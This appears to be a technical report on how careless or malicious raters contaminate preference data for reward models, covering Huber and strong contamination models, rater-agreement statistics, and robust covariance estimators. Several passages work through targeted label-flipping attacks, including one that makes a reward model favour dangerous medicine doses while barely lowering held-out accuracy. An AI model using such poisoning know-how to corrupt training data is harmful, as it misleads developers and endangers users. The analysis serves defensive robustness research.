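# Contamination models and robust elliptical estimators for unreliable raters in reward-model training

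## What is a reward model fitted to, and what does it mean for the data to be contaminated?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers to prompts. Developers train it on human judgements. A rater reads a prompt with two responses and says which is better, and training adjusts the network until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose recipe became the template around the launch of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Tülu 3, a later, fully open recipe, used about a million preference pairs. Newer recipes have more stages and take part of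 their reward from automatic checks, such as checks of mathematical answers, but DeepSeek's R1 still used preference-trained reward models in its last stage.

Some raters are careless, some misread the instructions, and a few may be malicious. Robust statistics provides a standard model for partly bad data and a family of estimators, called robust elliptical estimators, that give low weight to points far from the centre of an ellipsoidal cloud. Whether these estimators can find and discount bad raters depends on how the raters' work is represented in the estimator's input.

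### From a click to a fitted reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) established the approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using video clips instead of text. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. The program stored the two clips and the choice. If the contractor called the clips equally good, the program split the label evenly between them, and if the contractor could not compare them, it dropped the pair. For a language model, the stored record is one prompt, two responses and one rater's label, which this report calls a "comparison" from here on.

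To get from labels to scores one needs an assumption about how raters choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B), then a rater prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. The rater picks A 50% of the time at a margin of 0, 73% at a margin of 1, and about 95% at a margin of 3. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the margin. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

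Training picks the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. Writing w for the preferred response in comparison i and l for the rejected one, it minimises

$$L = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(w_i) - r(l_i)\big).$$

In a typical reward model, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, r is a small network sitting on the last layer of a pretrained language model. Suppose developers freeze the language model and make the part on top a single linear layer. Each response then has a fixed list of features φ, and its reward is a weighted sum θ·φ. The margin becomes θ·x, where x = φ(A) − φ(B) is the feature difference, and the Bradley–Terry model turns into

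$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x),$$

with y = 1 if the rater chose A and y = 0 otherwise. This is ordinary logistic regression without an intercept. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, state the reduction formally and add a useful bound. With features of length at most one, a policy that simply maximises the estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at most twice the error in θ. So in the linear case the damage from bad labels comes down to how far they push θ.

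To see how one click moves the weights, suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. Response A is correct and 50 words long, and response B is wrong and 250 words long. With two features, correctness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words, the difference between A and B is x = (1, −2). (Real features are the activations of a network, and there are thousands of them.) If the current weights are θ = (1.5, 0.25), the margin is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the predicted chance that the rater picks A is p = 0.73. The log-likelihood of one comparison has gradient (y − p)x, where y is 1 if the rater picks A and 0 if the rater picks B. Picking A moves the weights by a multiple of 0.27 × (1, −2), which raises the weight on correctness and lowers the weight on length. Picking B moves them by the same multiple of −0.73 × (1, −2), which is in the opposite direction and 2.7 times as far. No choice by the rater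 can make y − p exceed 1 in size, but x can be arbitrarily large unless somebody imposes a limit, which is why most of the theory assumes bounded features.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same likelihood but replaces r with a constant times the log of the ratio of a response's current probability under the model to its probability at the start of training. A wrong label therefore enters the likelihood through the same term in DPO as in reward-model training.

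Linear rewards are a simplification, but most of the theory assumes them. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, assume linear rewards partly because they know of no corruption-robust likelihood method beyond generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, get guarantees for general function classes. They replace the log loss with a squared loss on probabilities and assume that only the labels are corrupted.

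### Huber's mixture and the stronger adversary

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber was studying measurements that follow a normal distribution except for a fraction of gross errors. He wrote the distribution of the data as a mixture:

$$P = (1 - \epsilon)\,P_0 + \epsilon\,Q.$$

Here P₀ is the honest distribution, ε is the contamination rate, and Q can be any distribution. Each data point independently comes from P₀ with probability 1 − ε and from Q otherwise, so the number of bad points follows a binomial distribution (*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, 2026). Among 10,000 comparisons with ε = 0.1, the expected number of bad points is 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30.

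RLHF used a mixture of this form from the beginning. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the right answer is. This is Huber's formula with Q known to be a coin toss. They did not explain why they chose 10%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) instead fits the proportion of random answers to the data.

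Leaving Q unspecified creates a larger problem, because the labels then determine the margin only to within a range. Suppose raters compare the same two responses repeatedly, 10% of the labels come from Q, and A wins 73% of the time. If every bad label favoured A, then A's win rate among the honest labels is 70%, because 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 = 0.73. If every bad label favoured B, that rate is 81%. The margin could therefore be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.46, and collecting more labels would not narrow this range. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, prove the corresponding result for the mean of a Gaussian: under Huber's model, no estimator can get its error below the order of ε, even with unlimited data. Doing better requires knowing something about Q or about who produced which label.

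Diakonikolas and Kane mostly work with a harsher model, strong contamination, in which an adversary inspects n clean points, removes up to εn of them, and replaces those with arbitrary points. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that Huber's adversary can neither see the sample before acting nor remove clean points. The strong adversary can corrupt at most εn points, whereas the corrupted share in Huber's model is ε only on average, as *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) points out. Apart from that fluctuation, a method that is robust to strong contamination is also robust to Huber's, because the strong adversary can imitate the weaker one, but the converse does not hold in general.

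Papers on learning from preferences use these names loosely, so the definition of the attack is a safer guide than its name. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, say they use the standard Huber contamination model, but they define an attacker who inspects the data set and arbitrarily modifies up to a fraction ε of it, which is strong contamination. Nika and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, use the same definition and call it strong contamination. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the attack falls on random timesteps, as in Huber's model, but the attacker sees the true reward before altering it. SquareχPO does use Huber's mixture for preferences, drawing each label independently from the Bradley–Terry distribution with probability 1 − α and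 from an arbitrary distribution over the two labels with probability α.

In one sense, seeing the sample doesn't help an attacker much. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that an algorithm that works against an adversary who must commit in advance can be made to work against one who sees the whole sample, by collecting a larger sample and running the algorithm on a random part of it. But the general bound on the larger sample grows as the fourth power of the original size, so a method that needs 1,000 comparisons would need roughly a trillion, ignoring constants, which is too many to collect in practice. The theorem also compares adversaries with the same freedom to choose which data to corrupt, and that freedom matters a great deal in preference data.

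### Labels, responses and whole raters

Label contamination changes only the recorded preference, not the prompt or the two responses. Zhou, Wu and Orabona let an adversary inspect the data and then change up to a given fraction of the labels arbitrarily. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) uses a mixture whose contaminated part consists of comparisons with the honest preference reversed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) allows a limited number of label flips, and the attacker may use them to target a chosen policy.

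Contaminating responses changes the texts, and therefore the features and x. The attacker in Mandal and colleagues' model can change responses as well as flip labels, so their algorithm needs extra steps before it fits the reward. It first estimates the covariance of the feature differences robustly, rescales the data by it, and filters out suspicious points. It then fits the reward to the most plausible fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons.

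Suppose 3% of comparisons involve a medicine's dose, and the feature "states a dangerous dose" differs between the two responses only in those comparisons. Suppose the contamination rate is also 3%.

- If each label goes bad independently with probability 3%, as in SquareχPO, then about 3% of the dose comparisons have a bad label and the weight on the feature hardly moves.
- If an adversary may choose which 3% of the labels to flip, he flips every dose comparison, and the reward model learns to like dangerous doses.
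- If Huber's mixture applies to whole comparisons, Q can consist entirely of new dose comparisons with reversed labels. Honest ones make up 0.97 × 3% = 2.9% of the data and bad ones 3%, so slightly more than half of what the model sees on the subject is false.

*Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version for linear regression. Its algorithm tolerates corrupted outcomes at random positions, but at the same contamination rate no algorithm can do as well if the adversary chooses the positions or also changes the inputs. The proof uses a data set like the one above, in which only a small fraction of the points carry information about the parameter. Many estimators avoid this limit by assuming that the honest data are spread fairly evenly in all directions, which is a strong assumption for preference data about rare and dangerous topics.

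When a whole rater is bad, the wrong labels share a source. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) considers K voters, F of whom are "Byzantine", meaning that they may behave in any way. The others follow the Bradley–Terry model. One adversary may control all F Byzantine voters, and knows the honest votes, the true scores and the ranking algorithm. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) likewise splits the crowd into a faithful and an adversarial population. Usually a bad rater only chooses between texts that somebody else supplied, so the features are uncorrupted. A rater who writes the prompts can corrupt the features too.

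When labels come from raters, ε must be defined as a fraction of raters or a fraction of labels, because the two can differ. Suppose 95 honest raters label 100 comparisons each, while 5 careless raters, who barely read, label 475 each in the same time. The careless raters supply 2,375 of the 11,875 labels, so 5% of raters can contaminate 20% of the labels by working 4.75 times as fast. If an honest rater spends a minute per comparison, that means spending under 13 seconds, and payment by the comparison would encourage it. The careless raters would supply 9.5% of the labels at twice the honest pace, 34% at ten times, and half at nineteen times.

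A guarantee that covers 10% bad labels therefore doesn't apply to this crowd. One that covers 10% bad raters may apply, provided the method counts each rater once rather than once per label. The share of bad raters also varies more by chance than the share of bad labels would if labels were independent. If each of 100 raters is bad with probability 5%, about one crowd in sixteen will contain nine or more bad raters, nearly double the expected number. With thousands of independent labels, each bad with the same probability, the bad share would almost never reach 9%.

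### How much a bad point can move an estimate

Robust statistics has terms for how much contamination distorts an estimate. The list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is enough to define them. Its mean and median are both 4.

The numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean and a median of 4. If the 6 becomes 600, the mean jumps to 122.8 but the median stays at 4. The median is still 4 if the 5 also becomes 500. It moves only when a third number is corrupted. If the 4 becomes 400, for example, the median is 400. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, it is one fifth with five numbers and one millionth with a million. For the median, it is three fifths with five numbers and approaches one half as the list grows. One half is also a natural upper limit. Chen and colleagues explain that in regression, if half the data follow one model and half follow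 another, there is no way to tell from the data which half is uncontaminated. The same problem arises when half the raters in a crowd systematically reverse the shared preference.

The breakdown point concerns catastrophe. For the effect of a little contamination there is the influence function, which Huber (1972), in *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics*, under the name influence curve, counts among the basic tools for judging robust estimates. It takes Huber's mixture, puts all of Q at one point z, and measures how fast the estimate T starts to move as ε rises from zero:

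$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)P_0 + \epsilon\,\delta_z\big) - T(P_0)}{\epsilon},$$

where δ_z is the distribution that always gives z. For the mean this works out to z minus the mean, which grows without limit. A rough version is to add a sixth number to the list and see what happens. The last column below shows another estimator, which takes the median, throws away everything more than 5 from it, and averages the rest.

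| Number added | Mean | Median | Average of points within 5 of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 4.83 | 4.5 | 4.83 |
| 20 | 6.67 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 170 | 4.5 | 4 |

The median has a bounded influence function, so a value of 1,000 shifts it no further than a value of 7 does, but even extreme values still shift it. The estimator in the last column is redescending, meaning that its influence function grows at first and then falls back to zero for extreme points. This is useful against a hostile rater, whose labels should count for less the stranger they are, and eventually for nothing. However, it also discounts the labels of an honest rater with unusual judgement, and someone has to choose the cut-off, which is 5 here.

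The online textbook chapter *Robust estimators* describes deleting outliers before taking the mean as the traditional approach, and warns that it may need robust estimators too. In the list of six, which includes 1,000, the mean is 170 and the standard deviation is about 407. The 1,000 raises both so much that it lies only about two standard deviations from the mean, and a rule that flags points beyond three would miss it. Finding outliers reliably therefore requires measuring distances with a centre and a scale that the bad points could not move.

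A preference label has two possible values, and the Bradley–Terry model gives both a positive probability, so even honest raters sometimes choose the worse response. A single such choice therefore can't be identified as an outlier the way an extreme number in a list can. To weight raters by their distance from the rest, one must first represent each rater's labels as a point, using a representation that places bad raters far from the others.

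## How much preference data is wrong, and what does that do to the fitted reward?

Nobody knows the contamination rate of a real preference dataset, because nobody has the correct labels to check it against. Researchers can instead measure agreement, either how often two raters pick the same response or how often one rater makes the same choice twice.

### How often raters agree

Papers usually report agreement in two forms. One is the plain percentage. The other is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

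$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c},$$

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement between two raters who keep their habits but ignore the responses. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI agents handle private information, shows how far the two can diverge. Its raters agreed on 78.1% of preferences, with a kappa of 0.606. They agreed almost as often, 75.8% of the time, on whether a response omitted something, but there kappa was only 0.120. Raters flagged just 16.5% of responses for omissions, so two people flagging at random at that rate would already agree 72% of the time.

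Agreement of about four in five is common when raters have clear criteria. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 pairs of legal answers, reports around 80% from a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, which is fewer than 70. Open-ended chat gives lower figures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets and found a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. (These kappas penalise large disagreements more than small ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.606 above.)

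*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for the later Nvidia dataset of the same name, but the developers calculated it after filtering. They collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if even those three were far apart. Such a filter can produce agreement even from random labels. If five raters chose between A and B at random, at least three would always agree, so the three labels kept would be unanimous and kappa would be 1. HelpSteer3's six-point scale makes the effect weaker, and strict recruitment probably also raised agreement, but 0.890 is weak evidence of how well two raters agreed before the filter. For the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after similar filtering and the removal of raters whom the developers considered untrustworthy.

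Finding bad raters also requires knowing how many labels each one gave. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, lists these numbers for three datasets. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) covers a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The means below are total labels divided by the number of raters, so they would not show if a few raters gave most of the labels.

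| Dataset | Raters | Labels per rater | Raters per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 (median) | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | roughly 19 to 32 (mean) | 3 to 5 |
| MultiPref | 227 | 184 (mean) | 4 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 (median) | 1 |
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 90,051 | 2.7 (mean) | 1 |
| Anthropic HH | 115 | 1,473 (mean) | 1 |

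Anthropic's HH, one of the most widely used of these datasets, has by far the most labels per rater, but the public release doesn't show which rater gave which label. Agreement between raters can't be calculated either, because each prompt has only one rater.

Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, with 74% agreement where they had first called it much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few repeats, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Still, the people who asked the questions are the best placed to judge the answers,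 and they changed about a third of their choices.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings in existing datasets. In PRISM, where people score responses out of 100, they found 683 cases of one person scoring two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by 15 points or more. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 29% of the ratings of prompts with equivalent meaning differed by more than 15 points.

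### Where the figure of 20–40% comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often state that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong. The figure comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which includes a table of noise rates from earlier work. Most of those rates measure how often AI judges or reward models disagree with a reference label. The only row about humans, 19–37%, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

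In that study, 58 people, mostly graduate students whom the study treats as experts, compared answers from six models. Pairs of labelers agreed 81% of the time when neither declared a tie and 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third option, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time. These figures compare one person with another and involve no ground truth. Gao and colleagues, however, attribute the labels to crowd workers and call the disagreements noisy, meaning contrary to the ground truth.

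Estimating an error rate from disagreement requires further assumptions. If every comparison has one right answer and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e, two raters disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so 19% disagreement means an error rate of about 11%. The same 19% is also consistent with no contamination, if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and every comparison has a margin of 2.1. Each rater then picks the better response 89% of the time, and two raters agree 81% of the time.

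Disagreement rates can also understate error, because raters who miss the same false statement agree with each other. *Chatbot Arena* tested for this by having graduate students re-judge a sample of votes, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. Depending on the pair of models, the students agreed with each other on 79% to 90% of comparisons and with the site visitors who cast the original votes on 73% to 83%. The paper attributes the gap mostly to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors.

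That gap gives a rough error rate if we assume that visitors vote as experts would, except that a fraction ε of their votes is reversed. If experts agree with each other at rate E and with visitors at rate C, then ε = (E − C)/(2E − 1). This gives 18% for GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B and about 2% for GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The samples are small and the assumption is crude, so neither estimate is very reliable, but the difference between them is a reason to distrust any single error rate for "human preference data".

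Estimates for whole datasets vary even more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a "noise ratio" of 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 38.97% for HH and 47.77% for SHP, a collection of preferences from online forums. The SHP figure can't be a rate of random flips. If it were, no predictor could match more than about 52% of the labels, but Gao and colleagues list a reward model that matches about 74%. Either many of the labels counted as noise are correct, or the wrong ones follow a pattern that a model can learn.

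Raters often disagree because their preferences differ rather than because someone has made an error. Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of disputed comparisons by cause. Differences over length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, whereas errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers classified only 50 comparisons per dataset and agreed only moderately on the causes. But it seems safe to say that many dissenting raters have different tastes or values, and a contamination rate that counts them as bad is too high.

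### Careless raters

Some raters are clearly careless. *Chatbot Arena* identified 25 users by hand who had typed "hi" a hundred times, entered garbled text or done something similar. It then tried to detect them from their votes alone, by testing whether each user's votes looked like earlier votes on the same pairs of models. At the stricter of two settings, the test caught 13 of the 25 and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users. The users it missed behaved normally some of the time.

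*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements from paid raters, or 16%, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. This is not an error rate, since a distracted rater can still choose the better answer and an attentive one may have left a pair unfinished. Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explain almost none of the inconsistency. Selecting raters on those traits would therefore do little to reduce it.

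### Errors spread evenly

The damage depends on where the wrong labels fall. The mildest case is a label flip that strikes every comparison with the same probability ε, whatever the comparison is about. With margin m, a report of "A is better" can come from a rater who prefers A and whose label survives, or from one who prefers B and whose label flips:

$$P(\text{reported } A) = (1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \epsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = (1-2\epsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \epsilon.$$

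At ε = 0.2, a 90% preference becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 74%. The log-odds, which the reward model fits, fall from 2.20 to 1.05.

| True margin | Honest preference for A | Reported preference at ε = 0.2 | Apparent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

The order stays the same as long as ε is below one half, because the reported preference still rises with the margin. But the margins shrink unevenly, with small ones losing about 40% of their size and large ones losing two thirds, because no reported preference can exceed 80%. A linear reward can't reproduce that curve exactly, so the fit only approximates it.

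In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) model an inattentive chatbot user as someone who prefers A with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the preference in the whole population and η, between 0 and 1, is the user's attentiveness. Setting η = 1 − 2ε gives the equation above. A user with η = 0.6 behaves like one who chooses at random 40% of the time. On average, half of those random choices match the honest choice, so they do the same damage as reversing 20% of honest choices. Christiano and colleagues' assumption of 10% random answers corresponds to ε = 0.05.

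More data can compensate for label flips that occur with the same probability ε in every comparison. For small reward margins, the flips multiply the information in each label by (1 − 2ε)², so matching the precision of clean data takes 2.8 times as many labels at ε = 0.2, 25 times as many at 0.4, and 100 times as many at 0.45.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped growing shares of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models on the result. Accuracy held up fairly well even with 30% flipped, but the predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5 until the models' confidence no longer distinguished the datasets. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it falls later than confidence does.

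Gao and colleagues tested how label noise affects the language model trained on those labels. They treated one large reward model as the truth, used it to label pairs of responses, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, and trained a small language model on them with DPO. They then measured how often the trained model beat the model they started with. Below 30% noise, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% it could lower it by 20 to 30. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45% noise, but less than half when labels were completely random.

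Three ways of generating the noise did about equal harm, and the paper concludes that the harm depends on the rate of noise, not the type. That conclusion is a little too general for the experiment, in which one type of noise affected all comparisons equally and the other two mostly affected close calls, where a wrong label matters least. None of the three types concentrated errors on a particular subject.

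### Errors concentrated on one subject

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons concern a single topic, on which honest raters prefer A to B by 70:30. Suppose also that 5% of all labels, 500 of them, come from raters who work only on this topic and always choose B. The other 500 labels on the topic are honest and split 350 to 150, so A gets 350 votes in total and B gets 650. The preference for A changes from 70:30 to 35:65, its log-odds fall from 0.85 to −0.62, and the reward model learns to prefer the wrong response. If 500 label flips were instead spread evenly over all 10,000 comparisons, the topic would split 68:32.

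Under strong contamination, the attacker can see the honest labels and so needs to corrupt fewer of them. Reversing slightly more than 200 of the 700 votes for A, or about 2% of the dataset, is enough to change the majority.

This would hardly change held-out accuracy. Suppose honest raters also split 70:30 on the other 9,000 comparisons, and the developer tests the reward model on fresh labels from the same crowd. If all raters were honest, a perfectly fitted model would match 70% of labels. With the targeted contamination, it would match 65% on the topic, since it has learned the new majority, and 69.5% overall. The harmless, evenly spread flips would lower overall accuracy more, to 68%.

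Wrong labels can err in the same direction even without an attacker. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this link may come from the scale itself, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The finding also doesn't prove that the consistent raters are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. But if inconsistency does reflect poor judgement, the resulting errors make the reward more permissive, and collecting more labels from the same people would not cancel them out.

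### Why the weights collapse instead of exploding

Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* that adding a few bad points to the data can push the fitted weights of a logistic regression arbitrarily close to zero, though no number of added points can push them to infinity. In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, one extreme point can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

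A reward with a single feature shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 honest comparisons in which the feature difference is 1 and the true weight is 2, so that raters choose A 88% of the time, plus some comparisons with feature difference d and the wrong label. As in the boiled egg example, each comparison contributes (y − p)x to the gradient of the log-likelihood. At a weight of zero, p is one half for every comparison, so the honest comparisons contribute about 381 in total and each mislabelled one contributes −d/2. The fitted weight is zero when these contributions cancel.

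| Feature difference of the bad comparisons | Number needed to bring the weight to zero | Share of all data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 762 | 43% |
| 10 | about 76 | 7% |
| 100 | about 8 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

Increasing d for the bad point doesn't push the fitted weight further below zero. With one bad comparison at d = 1,000 the weight is −0.0005, and at d = 1,000,000 it is −0.000008. Once the weight is very slightly negative, the model confidently predicts the wrong label at the distant point, so y − p goes to zero and the point stops pushing the weight down.

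Croux and colleagues prove the general case for a model with an intercept and any number of features. However large the honest sample is, adding two points per feature is enough to force the fitted slopes close to zero. Both points lie far out along the feature's axis and have opposite labels, so a model with any appreciable slope on that feature would predict one of them badly wrong. With 4,000 features, that is 8,000 points, or 0.8% of a dataset with a million honest comparisons, and the share shrinks as the dataset grows. In this sense, the breakdown point of ordinary logistic regression is zero. The most damaging points, which Croux and colleagues call bad leverage points, combine unusual features with a wrong label. As a remedy, they test discarding points with outlying features before fitting.

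The theorem assumes unbounded feature differences, but a rater who only chooses between supplied responses can't create those. With bounded features, the top rows of the table apply, and it takes a substantial share of bad labels to flatten the reward completely. The theorem also covers only added points. The strong adversary, which replaces honest points, can drive the weights to infinity by removing every label that contradicts the trend. Croux and colleagues cite an earlier result that the number of replacements needed equals the number of observations in the overlap between the two classes. That number is large in preference data because honest raters often pick the worse response.

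Much less contamination can bias the weights without flattening them. In *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, Victoria-Feser (2002) simulated samples of 50 and 100 observations and reversed a small share of the labels. For one set of true weights, reversing only 1% of the labels biased the ordinary estimate. For another, the estimate stayed almost unbiased in some simulations with 5% reversed, and she had no explanation for the difference. Contamination generally shrank the estimated standard errors, so the contaminated estimates looked more precise than they were.

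Nothing looks alarming during training when a reward model's weights shrink toward zero. Croux and colleagues note that standard errors explode when weights go to infinity but not when they shrink to zero, which makes this failure harder to detect. A fully collapsed reward gives both responses about the same score, predicts 50% everywhere, and has a loss of log 2, or 0.693 per comparison. A partly collapsed one looks mediocre. If every comparison is a 90:10 preference, the best achievable loss is 0.325 with clean labels and 0.573 with 20% of them flipped. Honest raters working on closer calls, with 74:26 preferences, would also give 0.573, so the loss curve can't be used to distinguish careless raters from difficult comparisons.

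The shrinkage also affects reinforcement learning. Training usually maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point, so halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, and the model changes less than it should. A developer can compensate by lowering β. This works fairly well if the errors were spread evenly, but if some were concentrated on one topic, it also pushes the model harder towards the wrong responses on that topic.

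## How does a robust elliptical estimator downweight an outlier?

Each data point can represent a single comparison or a whole rater, so in this section ε refers to bad points of either kind. A robust elliptical estimator fits an ellipsoid to the main body of the data and bases each point's weight on its distance from the centre, relative to the ellipsoid's width in that direction.

### Ellipses and distances

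Novikov (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians*, defines a distribution as elliptical if its points have the form

$$x = \mu + \xi A U.$$

A point from an elliptical distribution has the form μ + ξAU, where μ is the centre, U is a direction drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, A is a fixed matrix that stretches and rotates U, and ξ is a random positive length independent of U. The distribution of ξ determines how heavy the tails are. One choice gives the Gaussian, and another gives the multivariate t, which produces extreme points far more often.

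The scatter matrix Σ = AAᵀ describes the shape and orientation of the ellipsoid. It has no fixed scale, because doubling A and halving ξ produces the same points. If the distribution has a covariance matrix, Σ is proportional to it, but Σ exists even when the tails are too heavy for a covariance matrix to exist.

The Mahalanobis distance of a point from the centre is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

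Substituting the first formula into the second gives d(x) = ξ, so in an elliptical distribution the Mahalanobis distance depends only on the random length, not the direction. For Gaussian data in p dimensions, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, and a common rule flags points whose d² exceeds the 97.5% quantile of that distribution. In two dimensions, that means d² above 7.38, or d above 2.72.

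### Why the ordinary covariance misses outliers

The rule needs μ and Σ, and the obvious estimates are the sample mean and covariance. Outliers distort both and so go undetected, as the 1,000 did in the list of six numbers. This effect is called masking. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, show it with 59 Italian wines. With two chemical measurements per wine, ordinary distances reveal three mild outliers, whereas robust distances reveal eight. With all 13 measurements, ordinary distances flag no wines, while robust distances show seven that clearly stand out. *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) describes the same failure in chemical measurements from different laboratories, where outliers for many elements inflated the covariance so much that every laboratory appeared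 normal.

Masking can hide a cluster of outliers however far it is from the other points. If a fraction ε of the points sit together at one place, their squared distance under the sample mean and covariance can't exceed (1 − ε)/ε, because moving the cluster outwards stretches the ellipse at the same rate. With ε = 12% the limit is 7.33, just under the two-dimensional cut-off, so the rule never flags the cluster. In 100 dimensions the cut-off rises to about 130, and a cluster of only 0.8% of the points goes unflagged.

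The opposite error, swamping, happens when outliers distort the fit so much that clean points look like outliers. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) simulates 200 cases, 20 of them outliers, and fits an ordinary regression. The outliers pull the fit towards themselves, which shrinks their own residuals and pushes those of many clean cases past the cut-off. If the cases were raters, using this cut-off would mean discarding careful raters and keeping careless ones.

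### Maronna's M-estimators

Maronna (1976), in *Robust M-Estimators of Multivariate Location and Scatter*, replaced the sample covariance with a weighted one whose weights depend on distance. With the centre fixed at zero, his estimate solves

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(s_i)\, x_i x_i^\top, \qquad s_i = x_i^\top V^{-1} x_i.$$

The weights and V depend on each other, so a program computes them iteratively. It starts with an initial guess for V, computes every point's squared distance s, turns the distances into weights, recomputes V, and repeats until V stops changing. When the centre is unknown, a second equation defines it as a weighted mean of the points.

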